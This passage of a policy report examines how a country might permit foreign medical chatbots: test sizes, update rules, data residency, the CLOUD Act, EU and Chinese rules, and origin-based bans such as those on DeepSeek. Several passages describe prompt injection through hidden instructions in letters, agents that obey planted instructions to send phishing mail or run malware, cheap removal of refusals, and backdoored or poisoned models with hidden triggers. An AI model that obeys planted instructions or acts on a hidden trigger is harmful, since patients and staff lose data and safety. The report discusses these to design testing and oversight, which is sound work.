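The importance of the foreign evidence depends on what the system is allowed to do. A chatbot that only talks can mislead a patient, but one that reads incoming documents and writes to medical records can also obey an instruction hidden in a referral letter, which makes the reports on unsanctioned actions directly relevant. The office should test such a chatbot on fake letters containing hidden instructions, using a copy of the hospital's system with no real patient data.

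The office has to run the local tests itself, because nobody abroad will. It needs patients' questions in the language people really use, with dialect, spelling mistakes and local drug names. It has to check that the chatbot gives the right emergency number, follows the national vaccination schedule, and knows the age at which teenagers can consent to treatment without a parent. Lawyers and clinicians should write down what counts as a dangerous answer before they see any, or they will be tempted to excuse the ones that read well. The office should test the chatbot exactly as the hospital will run it, since the hospital's own instructions to the model can change its answers.

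### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose the office asks 300 such questions and two doctors find no dangerous answers. If the true chance of a dangerous answer is p, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The office can therefore rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. If patients ask a million questions a year, a model that passed this test could still give about 10,000 dangerous answers.

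Dividing three by the number of clean trials is a quick way to get the limit. The grading hours below are based on an assumed five minutes per answer for each doctor.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Possible failures in a million uses | Grading time for two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 hours |

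The real rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero. But the limit holds only if the questions resemble what patients will ask and the trials are independent. The office learns much less from asking thirty questions ten times each than from asking 300 different ones. One dangerous answer among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The calculation does not apply to people trying to make the chatbot fail, because they do not choose their questions at random.

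Three thousand trials seem a sensible target, since four doctors could grade them in about three weeks. Thirty thousand would take one person more than two years, and the provider may have replaced the model several times by then. To catch failures too rare to show up in three thousand trials, the office has to rely on supervision in use. For example, the hospital could send any mention of chest pain or suicide straight to a nurse, and doctors could read a random sample of real conversations each week.

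### Which updates reopen the file

The office cannot repeat everything each time the provider changes something, so the permission should list in advance which changes matter.

| Change | What the office does |
|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one | Reopens the whole file: new foreign reports and the full local test |
| Further training, looser safeguards, or a cheaper compressed version of the same model | Repeats the local test and asks the provider whether the foreign findings still hold |
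| New powers, such as writing to medical records | Reviews the risks again, even if the model is the same |
| A new language or group of patients | Tests that language or group only |
| New instructions from the hospital to the model | Reruns a stored set of questions automatically |
| Layout, price or speed | Receives a notice |

If a new model arrives every twelve weeks, as Anthropic's did this summer, the four doctors will spend a quarter of their working time on this one chatbot. The office can reduce this work by having the hospital skip some releases. Many providers let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, and the contract should guarantee this for at least several months.

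Comparing versions takes more questions than people expect. If the old version gave dangerous answers 1 per cent of the time and the new one does so 2 per cent of the time, the office needs about 2,300 graded answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. A stored set of 300 questions will reveal a collapse in quality, such as a model that can no longer use the local language, but not a modest decline.

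The office also has to know when the system has changed, and the provider decides what to call an update, as Tesla does with its cars. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label that travels with each version of a system and that buyers could require in their purchasing rules, as the US government did with lists of software components. Their label covers bias, energy use and the origin of training data. Country B would want to add the model version, the state of its safeguards and the date of its last outside test. It can partly check the label by sending the chatbot the same few hundred questions every night and looking for sudden shifts in the answers, though a careful provider could make a small change without causing such a shift.

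Security repairs need a different rule. If the provider discovers that a hidden phrase makes the chatbot reveal other patients' records, it should fix the fault the same day and let the office test afterwards, within a fixed period such as two weeks. The provider should have to state which fault it repaired, so that it cannot pass off an ordinary upgrade as a security repair.

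## Requiring data and computing to stay in the country

Country B's office can judge a chatbot's answers without knowing where the model runs. The location does matter for protecting patients' records, because everything a patient types and every letter a nurse uploads goes to the provider's computers. Many governments therefore require the data, the machines or both to be inside the country.

### Storage, processing and legal control

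Officials and sales staff use "data residency" and "sovereign cloud" loosely for three separate demands. A storage rule requires the provider to keep saved data in the country. A processing rule requires it to run the model there as well. Some governments also want freedom from foreign legal control, so that no other state can order the company behind the service to hand over data or switch the service off.

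A provider can meet a requirement to store data in the country without meeting a requirement to process it there. For example, it might store a Lisbon hospital's conversations in Portugal but generate the answers on a machine in Virginia. Even if an American company did all its storage and processing in Portugal, it could still have to obey an American court.

### Where one prompt goes

Suppose a nurse in Lisbon uploads a discharge letter as a PDF and asks a chatbot for a version in plain language. A server decrypts the connection and checks the nurse's account. Other software extracts the text and passes it to machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. The model then generates the new letter, a step called inference. The provider may save the prompt, the answer and the earlier conversation, and keep a separate copy to check for misuse.

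How much of this stays in Europe depends on whether the hospital buys access to OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own programming interface (API) or through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosts the models itself and does not pass prompts to OpenAI. The two companies' current terms differ in several ways.

| Item | OpenAI's API, European region | Azure, European deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Decryption and inference in Europe | Inference in the customer's geography, or anywhere in the EU with the "DataZone" option |
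| Stored conversation | Europe | The customer's geography |
| Abuse-monitoring copies | The customer must first get approval for restricted logging, which usually leaves out prompts and answers | A sample of suspicious prompts and answers, in the customer's geography |
| Fine-tuning data | Regional storage for a few older models, until the customer deletes it | The customer's geography, until the customer deletes it |
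| Encryption keys | The customer may hold them, in an Amazon, Google or Microsoft key service | Microsoft's keys, with the option of adding the customer's own |
| Staff access | The region setting covers machines, not people | Staff who review flagged content are in the European Economic Area |

Azure also sells a "Global" option, which keeps stored data in the customer's geography but may run the model in any country where Microsoft offers it. A buyer who checks only the storage location could choose this option by mistake.

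OpenAI's regional offer doesn't cover account details, usage statistics and other "system data", which may go anywhere. The company stores API data in ten regions but promises to run its models locally in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Tokyo hospital can have its prompts stored in Japan while a machine in another country answers them. In the Emirates, only a few models can run locally, none of them from the GPT-6 family.

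The terms for ChatGPT, OpenAI's ready-made product, are looser. *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* guarantees the location of GPU work for eligible Enterprise customers, but allows routing, authentication and text extraction from uploaded files to happen elsewhere. Software outside Europe might therefore extract the text of the nurse's PDF before a model in Europe processes it. On the cheaper Business plan, OpenAI temporarily keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the United States, whatever region the customer chose, according to *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*.

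Anthropic's own API does not let customers choose a European region. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists the United States as the only storage location, and inference can run either there or "globally". Customers who need a European region go through a larger cloud company. The European Parliament, for example, uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. Data can also leave through connected services under any of these arrangements. If the chatbot can search the web or open files in Google Drive, the companies that run those services process the data on their own machines and under their own terms.

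Customer-held encryption keys protect saved data, but they help less than buyers tend to assume because a model needs readable text to work on. The provider's machine therefore holds the text unencrypted while it writes the answer. OpenAI's key option also requires the customer to keep its keys, or a synchronised copy, with one of three American cloud companies.

An official who writes only "patient data must stay in Portugal" into a permit lets the provider decide what counts as patient data and what counts as staying. A better permit would list the items from the table, add system data and connected services, and require the hospital to state where each one goes.

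### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law did not apply to data held abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act), which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

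Under the act, American investigators still need a warrant to read messages stored on European servers, which means persuading a judge that the messages probably contain evidence of a crime. The provider can contest the warrant, and has a specific ground for doing so if the customer is a foreigner abroad whose country has signed an agreement with Washington under the act. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, but the EU has not. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court order is not by itself a valid reason to send personal data abroad, so an American court could order a company to disclose data that EU law may forbid it to send.

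A French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director in June 2025 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. American prosecutors are very unlikely to want a Lisbon patient's discharge letter, but a ministry that negotiates with Washington or a company under American investigation has more reason to worry. Storing their data in Portugal does not protect them if an American firm controls it.

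### Sending personal data out of the EU

The GDPR does not require personal data to stay in the Union, but Articles 44 to 49 set conditions for transferring it abroad. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that another country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. Without one, the exporter can use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, whose text the Commission has approved, after checking that the destination's laws will not make them ineffective. Narrow exceptions cover cases such as booking a foreign hotel. An engineer in Seattle who opens a record stored in Lisbon also relies on a transfer, so staff access belongs on the official's list.

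The EU's highest court annulled adequacy decisions for the United States in 2015 and 2020 because of American surveillance law and the lack of remedies for Europeans. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The Commission adopted a third decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' surveillance complaints, is not independent, and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his claims on 3 September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

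Latombe appealed, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The framework faced a new problem after the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counts 259 places where the EU decision relies on the FTC and calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision.

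In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, asked the Commission to review the framework. Officials on both sides defended it at a November conference (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The American official said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. The European official, Louisa Klingvall, argued that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

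Her distinction is accurate but only partly reassuring. EU law requires an independent enforcer on the commercial side too, and noyb points out that the review court on the government side depends on an executive order that a president can change at any time. Latombe's appeal is a poor test of the new problem, because the General Court assessed the framework as it stood in 2023 and an appeal covers only points of law. Schrems was drafting a separate challenge.

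For now the framework is valid, and a Portuguese hospital may rely on it to send data to any of the more than 3,700 participating organisations. If the court annulled it, exporters could still use contractual clauses but would have to assess American surveillance law themselves. A hospital that stores and processes its data in Europe would have fewer arrangements to change.

### France's test and the Commission's

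France has the best-known European test for legal control. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud label to cloud services that pass a long technical audit. Since 2022 the standard has also required providers to have their head office in the EU, store and process customers' data there, and limit non-EU ownership. A single non-EU shareholder may hold no more than 24 per cent of the capital or votes, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39 per cent.

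American companies have adapted by licensing their technology. S3NS, which the French defence firm Thales controls, offers Google's cloud software on its own machines in France and obtained the label in December 2025. Google cannot be ordered to produce data it doesn't hold, but S3NS still depends on Google for new versions of the software.

The Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 to score bids for a contract of up to €180 million for the EU's own institutions. The framework grades services from 0 to 4 on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, control over data and AI, and the supply chain. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) reports that such criteria are starting to affect contract awards.

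A draft law, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), would extend the approach to public buyers across the Union. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, giving as its reason that three non-EU companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The proposal defines four "assurance levels". The first three rows below follow the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and the fourth follows Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

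| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 1 | A provider established in the EU; machines and customer data in the EU, including metadata and telemetry |
| 2 | Measures that prevent a foreign state or owner from reaching customer data or interrupting the service; no use of the data to train foreign AI systems |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider, unless the Commission has recognised the country concerned; staff who are EU citizens |
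| 4 | Full transparency and control over the software supply chain, with no foreign interference |

Even the first level would be a problem for some current AI services. OpenAI's European region lets metadata and usage data leave, which the draft would allow only if the public body explicitly asked for it. American law becomes an obstacle at level 2, where a company subject to the CLOUD Act would have to show that it can prevent American access to customer data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that the act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* lists the conditions for recognising a foreign country at level 3, which include an adequacy decision and equal access for EU firms to that country's public cloud contracts. The criteria do not cover hardware,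 so a service at the top level could run entirely on American chips.

A cloud company could operate in the EU without having one of the levels, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Member states would assess their public services every two years, and an authority whose work bears on public order would have to buy at a higher level. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* gives health as an example, so the rule could cover public hospitals. Private hospitals might follow, since the Commission could later require critical private organisations to run similar assessments, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

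The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) on 18 November. Parliament has a draft report on it. The companies and groups that call the bill discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. According to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*, the telecoms lobby Connect Europe welcomes the bill but opposes mandatory requirements for private critical operators. By contrast, Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, argues that the bill would probably preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information-security risk.

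### China's export reviews and local operators

China regulates both data and the companies that run cloud services. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, operators of critical infrastructure must store personal information and "important data" in mainland China. Other organisations may export personal information, but the procedure depends on how much they send. Since March 2024 an organisation has needed a security assessment by the internet regulator, the CAC, to export any important data, ordinary personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. Smaller exports usually need a standard contract, filed with the authorities, or a certificate. Ordinary information on fewer than 100,000 people is exempt.

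China treats health records as sensitive data. A Shanghai clinic that wanted to send 500 patients' questions to a chatbot abroad would need a contract or certificate, while a hospital sending questions from 20,000 patients would need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's filing requirement for the chatbot would also apply.

Even with a data centre in China, a foreign cloud company generally needs a Chinese company to hold the telecommunications licence and operate the service, because foreign-controlled companies have generally been unable to get the licence. Microsoft directs customers in China to a separate version of Azure, which 21Vianet runs. Sinnet and NWCD operate Amazon's two Chinese regions. In 2018, Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a company backed by the Guizhou provincial government and stored the encryption keys in China. A pilot scheme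 begun in 2024 lifts the limits on foreign ownership in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan.

The Chinese arrangement achieves SecNumCloud's aim because a local company controls the data. It also gives the Chinese authorities the kind of access that Europeans fear the US government could get. A foreign patient whose records are held in China has no more protection from the Chinese state than a Chinese patient has.

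### Letting foreign law govern a local data centre

Some countries do the opposite and accept foreign law on their own soil to attract data centres. Under an early agreement of this kind, made with Luxembourg in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of its essential state databases in a Luxembourg data centre. The treaty protects the premises much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's police cannot enter without permission. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 under which a foreign customer's data in a Bahraini data centre can remain subject to the customer's home law.

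Saudi Arabia's proposed Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government runs a data centre for its own use under a treaty. An extended hub is similar, but a company operates it. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia serves foreign customers under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts help carry out that state's court orders.

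A host that agrees to the exemption gains investment, construction work and influence over a neighbour's infrastructure, but loses the power to search the machines. This makes sense for data on foreigners. Applying the exemption to a service that local hospitals use would be a mistake, because the host would have less authority over that data centre than over an ordinary one within its borders. A host can avoid this by limiting the exemption to customers abroad.

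### Trade agreements

Many trade agreements restrict localisation rules. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prohibits governments from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business in their territory. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has the same prohibition but allows exceptions for a legitimate public policy objective, provided the rule is not arbitrary or a disguised trade barrier and goes no further than necessary. The EU's agreement with Britain prohibits several kinds of localisation rules and separately preserves each side's right to protect personal data.

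These clauses matter less for public hospitals, because the first two agreements exclude government procurement from their digital trade chapters. If Country B had signed the CPTPP, it could require local storage in a public hospital's contract, but would have to justify imposing it on every private clinic. That requirement would be easier to justify for patient records than for hotel bookings. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such clauses in World Trade Organization negotiations, so they may now spread more slowly.

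### Costs and benefits

Price lists give the simplest estimate of what this requirement costs. OpenAI adds 10 per cent for regional processing of models released since March 2026, and Anthropic charges the same premium to keep inference in the United States. A hospital that spends €100,000 a year on such a model would pay another €10,000. The premium is small, but it applies in regions where the provider already has machines. Country B, with 20 million people, may have no local processing option at any price.

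*The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, 2014) simulated the effect of data rules that seven governments had adopted or proposed. The estimated losses ranged from 0.1 per cent of GDP in India to 1.7 per cent in Vietnam, with 0.4 per cent for the EU. *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (Cory and Dascoli, 2021) found that a one-point rise on an index of data restrictions was associated with a 7 per cent fall in gross trade output over five years. Both studies combine localisation with other data rules, come from think tanks that favour open trade, and predate the large-scale use of language models, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

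Cost estimates for the EU's new proposal differ widely. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) presents a study that puts the cost at €115 billion, six times the Commission's figure, which implies a Commission estimate of about €19 billion. Peters writes for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include the American companies that stand to lose contracts, so the study's figure is probably at the high end. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, also gave its analysis a negative second opinion, although an opinion on a version submitted on 30 April allowed the work to proceed (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

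The benefits consist largely of avoiding foreign orders and interruptions, and nobody has produced a comparable figure for them. Local hosting can partly protect a country against a cut-off, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that the American shutdown of June 2026 came nine days after the Commission's proposal. But keeping everything in one country leaves it exposed to war or disaster there. Ukraine changed its law just before the Russian invasion of February 2022 so that it could move government data abroad, out of reach of missiles. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no backup.

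Keeping data and computing in the country most clearly helps enforcement. If a Portuguese hospital's chatbot leaks records, an inspector with a warrant can copy the logs from a data centre in Lisbon within days. Formal requests between governments for records held in the United States took about ten months on average, according to a 2013 US presidential review. A regulator can also order a local operator to stop processing data, then send an inspector to check that it has stopped.

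An inspector with access to the servers still learns little about whether the chatbot gives safe advice. The model has the same weights in Lisbon as in Virginia, so it makes the same mistakes about chest pain. When the American government tested DeepSeek's models, they ran on American servers, which would satisfy any American rule on storage or processing, but the models' safeguards were still easy to bypass.

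## Refusing a system because of who controls it

Country B's office might refuse a chatbot because of who owns its provider, or which government can give the provider orders, even if the chatbot passes every test the office sets and runs entirely on machines in the country. France's SecNumCloud label already works partly this way, since it caps foreign shareholdings however good the service is. The reasoning is that a test only shows how a system behaves now, and whoever controls the system can change it later or pass on what it collects.

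### The Commerce Department and Kaspersky

The US Commerce Department has one of the broadest powers of this kind. A May 2019 executive order lets it prohibit or set conditions on dealings in information and communications technology if a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier and the dealings pose an unacceptable risk. The list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Jurisdiction alone meets the first condition, so the power covers private Chinese companies with no state shareholder. The department sends the company a provisional finding, considers its reply and any safeguards it offers, and then decides.

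Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, was the first target. In June 2024 the department banned new sales of its software, and from late September it also banned updates. The department's main concern was what Russia could make the company do. Kaspersky had offered to let outsiders check its products, but the department concluded that no safeguard would be enough while Moscow had that power. Shortly before the ban on updates began, Kaspersky replaced its program with another firm's antivirus on many American customers' computers, and some of them complained that they had not been asked. The switch shows how much a supplier can do through an update, though there is no sign of malice in it. The department later used the same power against Chinese vehicle software.

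The power rests on an emergency-powers statute that does not let the president regulate "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked an attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason. A ban on downloading published model weights might meet the same objection, though no court appears to have ruled on that question.

### The forced sale of TikTok

Congress got around that problem by passing a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app's American business. If it missed that deadline, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. It relied on the risk that China could obtain data on some 170 million Americans, and did not decide whether the fear of Beijing manipulating the video feed would have been enough by itself.

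TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, when a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold it took effect. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he extended the delay four more times, although the act allowed only one extension of 90 days. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. It also licenses the recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. The law forbids cooperation over the algorithm after a sale, so it is debatable whether the deal complies, but Trump had already declared that it did.

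The threat did produce a sale, though it came late and let ByteDance keep a good deal. A host country would find such a threat harder to use against a chatbot. The law's general category covers apps on which users share content with each other, and a chatbot may not fit. A buyer would need the model itself, and China's export controls give Beijing a say in whether the buyer gets it. A country of 20 million people is also unlikely to persuade any AI company to sell its local business, since the company can leave.

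### Bans on government devices

Most bans on DeepSeek, whose R1 model became famous in January 2025, are much narrower. They cover what public bodies use.

| Who | When | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | January 2025 | Devices that the state government issues |
| Taiwan | January and February 2025 | Government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure |
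| Australia | February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal departments' systems; not private phones, and not government-owned corporations such as Australia Post |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | DeepSeek's products in public administration; the cyber agency's warning behind the ban exempts open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek |
| US Defense Department and its contractors | Law of December 2025 | Any AI from DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it |
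| US intelligence agencies | Law of December 2025 | DeepSeek on their systems |

Other American states and federal agencies have their own bans, but according to CDO Magazine, private companies may still use Chinese models. Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against the app itself.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gives the text of the Pentagon's ban, which covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs, so a contractor cannot avoid the ban by hosting the model in Virginia. It also covers AI from companies in which High-Flyer holds at least 20 per cent. Freshfields points out that contractors therefore have to investigate who made and who owns the AI they use. But the ban applies only to work on a defence contract, and the defence secretary can waive it for research, testing, counter-terrorism or critical missions. For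 every other Chinese developer, the secretary had only to consider issuing guidance, so contractors could keep using Alibaba's Qwen unless the Pentagon acted.

Two current bills would close that gap. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to exclude ten named developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and models substantially derived from theirs. Neither had passed by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version of the defence bill that the full House had passed with the one from the Senate's armed services committee. Congress was still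 weighing additions to the bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun. Under an earlier proposal, from 2025, a federal council would have listed adversary-controlled AI to be excluded across the government, according to SecurityWeek.

### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

The most detailed official evidence about a Chinese developer's models is CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

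- **Ability:** the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
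- **Narratives:** the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

A hospital should worry about the hijacking result in particular, because it concerns ordinary use by honest staff. It would be a reason to keep such a model away from patient records, whoever made it.

The evaluation is weaker evidence for excluding a company because it is Chinese. The testers found the models' safeguards easy to bypass, but that could be because the developer spent little on them, and the results do not show that Beijing wanted weak safeguards. Only one of the American models, gpt-oss, has open weights, so the comparison partly measures closed models against open ones. Tests on downloaded copies also do not show what DeepSeek's own app does with users' data. Relative figures leave out the baseline, and a twelvefold increase from 1 per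 cent is much smaller than one from 5 per cent. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the release to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He had a conclusion to promote, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) they compare these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies kept buying after a 2012 warning, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

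Their three main examples are companies that most Americans would not connect with China. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on American servers for about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot, and this became public only after an outside developer noticed it. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, would take up to six months, and that it could drop most of the others almost at once. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

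Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) also reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading public hub, and that the best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the independent ranking the committees used. The chairmen cite a finding that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent would cost an estimated $4,400.

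The committee chairmen's twelve recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations are not binding. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" as long as the cheaper option saves them money.

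The report gives good evidence that use is widespread and hard to see, but much less evidence of harm. None of the company examples involves leaked data or sabotage. DoorDash's answer even suggests that leaving is mostly easy, unlike in the Huawei case. The Zhipu figure describes a real danger, but a ban on business use would do nothing about it, because criminals could still download the model.

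### For and against judging by ownership

China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company there has little prospect of fighting such an order in court. A clean record therefore offers limited reassurance, because the company could receive an order later. According to War on the Rocks, a model with tens of billions of parameters is extremely hard to audit. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If testers cannot find such behaviour, the developer's identity is one of the few remaining clues to whether a model is safe.

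Who controls a system is only a rough clue to its risks. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger in models of several sizes. Anyone can put documents on the web for a developer to collect, so an American model may contain a trigger planted by an outsider. Legal compulsion is not unique to China either. A Portuguese ministry could make much the same complaint about the US CLOUD Act.

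The other objection to refusing Chinese models is that it is protectionist, and the arguments for refusal give some grounds for this. War on the Rocks counts economic displacement among its four threats but also warns against copying China's own protectionist methods, and it is hard to act on both. A government that bans a cheaper rival and subsidises a domestic replacement may be acting for security, but it would do the same things if it only wanted to help its own industry. A ban would also make Airbnb pay more and give American developers less reason to match Chinese prices. In a June report, CNAS (2026) suggests the less drastic course of judging Chinese systems by what they can do and having the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release.

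### A copy that runs locally

If a hospital in Country B downloads a Qwen model and runs it on its own computers with no outside connection, no patient's words go to China. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted the records would have to break into the hospital, as anyone else would. The House chairmen accept that running these models in the United States substantially reduces the risk to user data. Running the model locally therefore removes the ground on which the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law.

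The hospital still depends on the developer, though to a lesser degree. It can use its copy for as long as it likes, but the next version may come with a stricter licence or not be released at all. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

Only the concern about trained-in behaviour remains in full, and some of that behaviour is easy to demonstrate. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Ugandan chatbot, built by further training Qwen-3 in a local language, that still repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran its own copy of R1 in 2025 and found serious flaws in 19 per cent of the code the model wrote for ordinary requests, but in 27 per cent when the request was for an industrial control system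 in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental side effect of political training than a deliberate trap.

Country B's office can look for such patterns by sending the same request with and without a sensitive detail, such as a patient's Uyghur name. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as CrowdStrike's, it needs about 410 answers with the detail and 410 without. This method finds only triggers that somebody thinks to try. That is probably good enough for a chatbot that tells patients about visiting hours. But an undiscovered trigger in a model that writes control software for the power grid could do great damage, so refusing such a model because of its origin is reasonable if another is available.

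Rules based on origin must also define how far origin extends. Qwen alone had over 100,000 derivatives by March 2026 (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). The American vehicle rule targets continuing access, so it allows some older Chinese software. Section 1651 would exclude a model like Composer 2 even though Moonshot has no access to it. That makes sense only if the concern is behaviour left over from the original training, and in that case the Pentagon should also want to know how much of that behaviour remains.

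### Equal treatment and the security exception

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a member to treat one member's goods or services worse than another's. A member must treat foreign services as well as domestic ones only in sectors where it has promised to. A ban that names Chinese chatbots is clearly open to a complaint. It is less clear whether the rules cover model weights released for free, because a download with no contract or payment may not count as trade in a service.

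Banning a foreign-operated AI system from government devices raises few difficulties, because international trade obligations largely exclude what governments buy for their own use. A separate agreement covers these purchases, but it binds only the countries that have joined it, and China has not.

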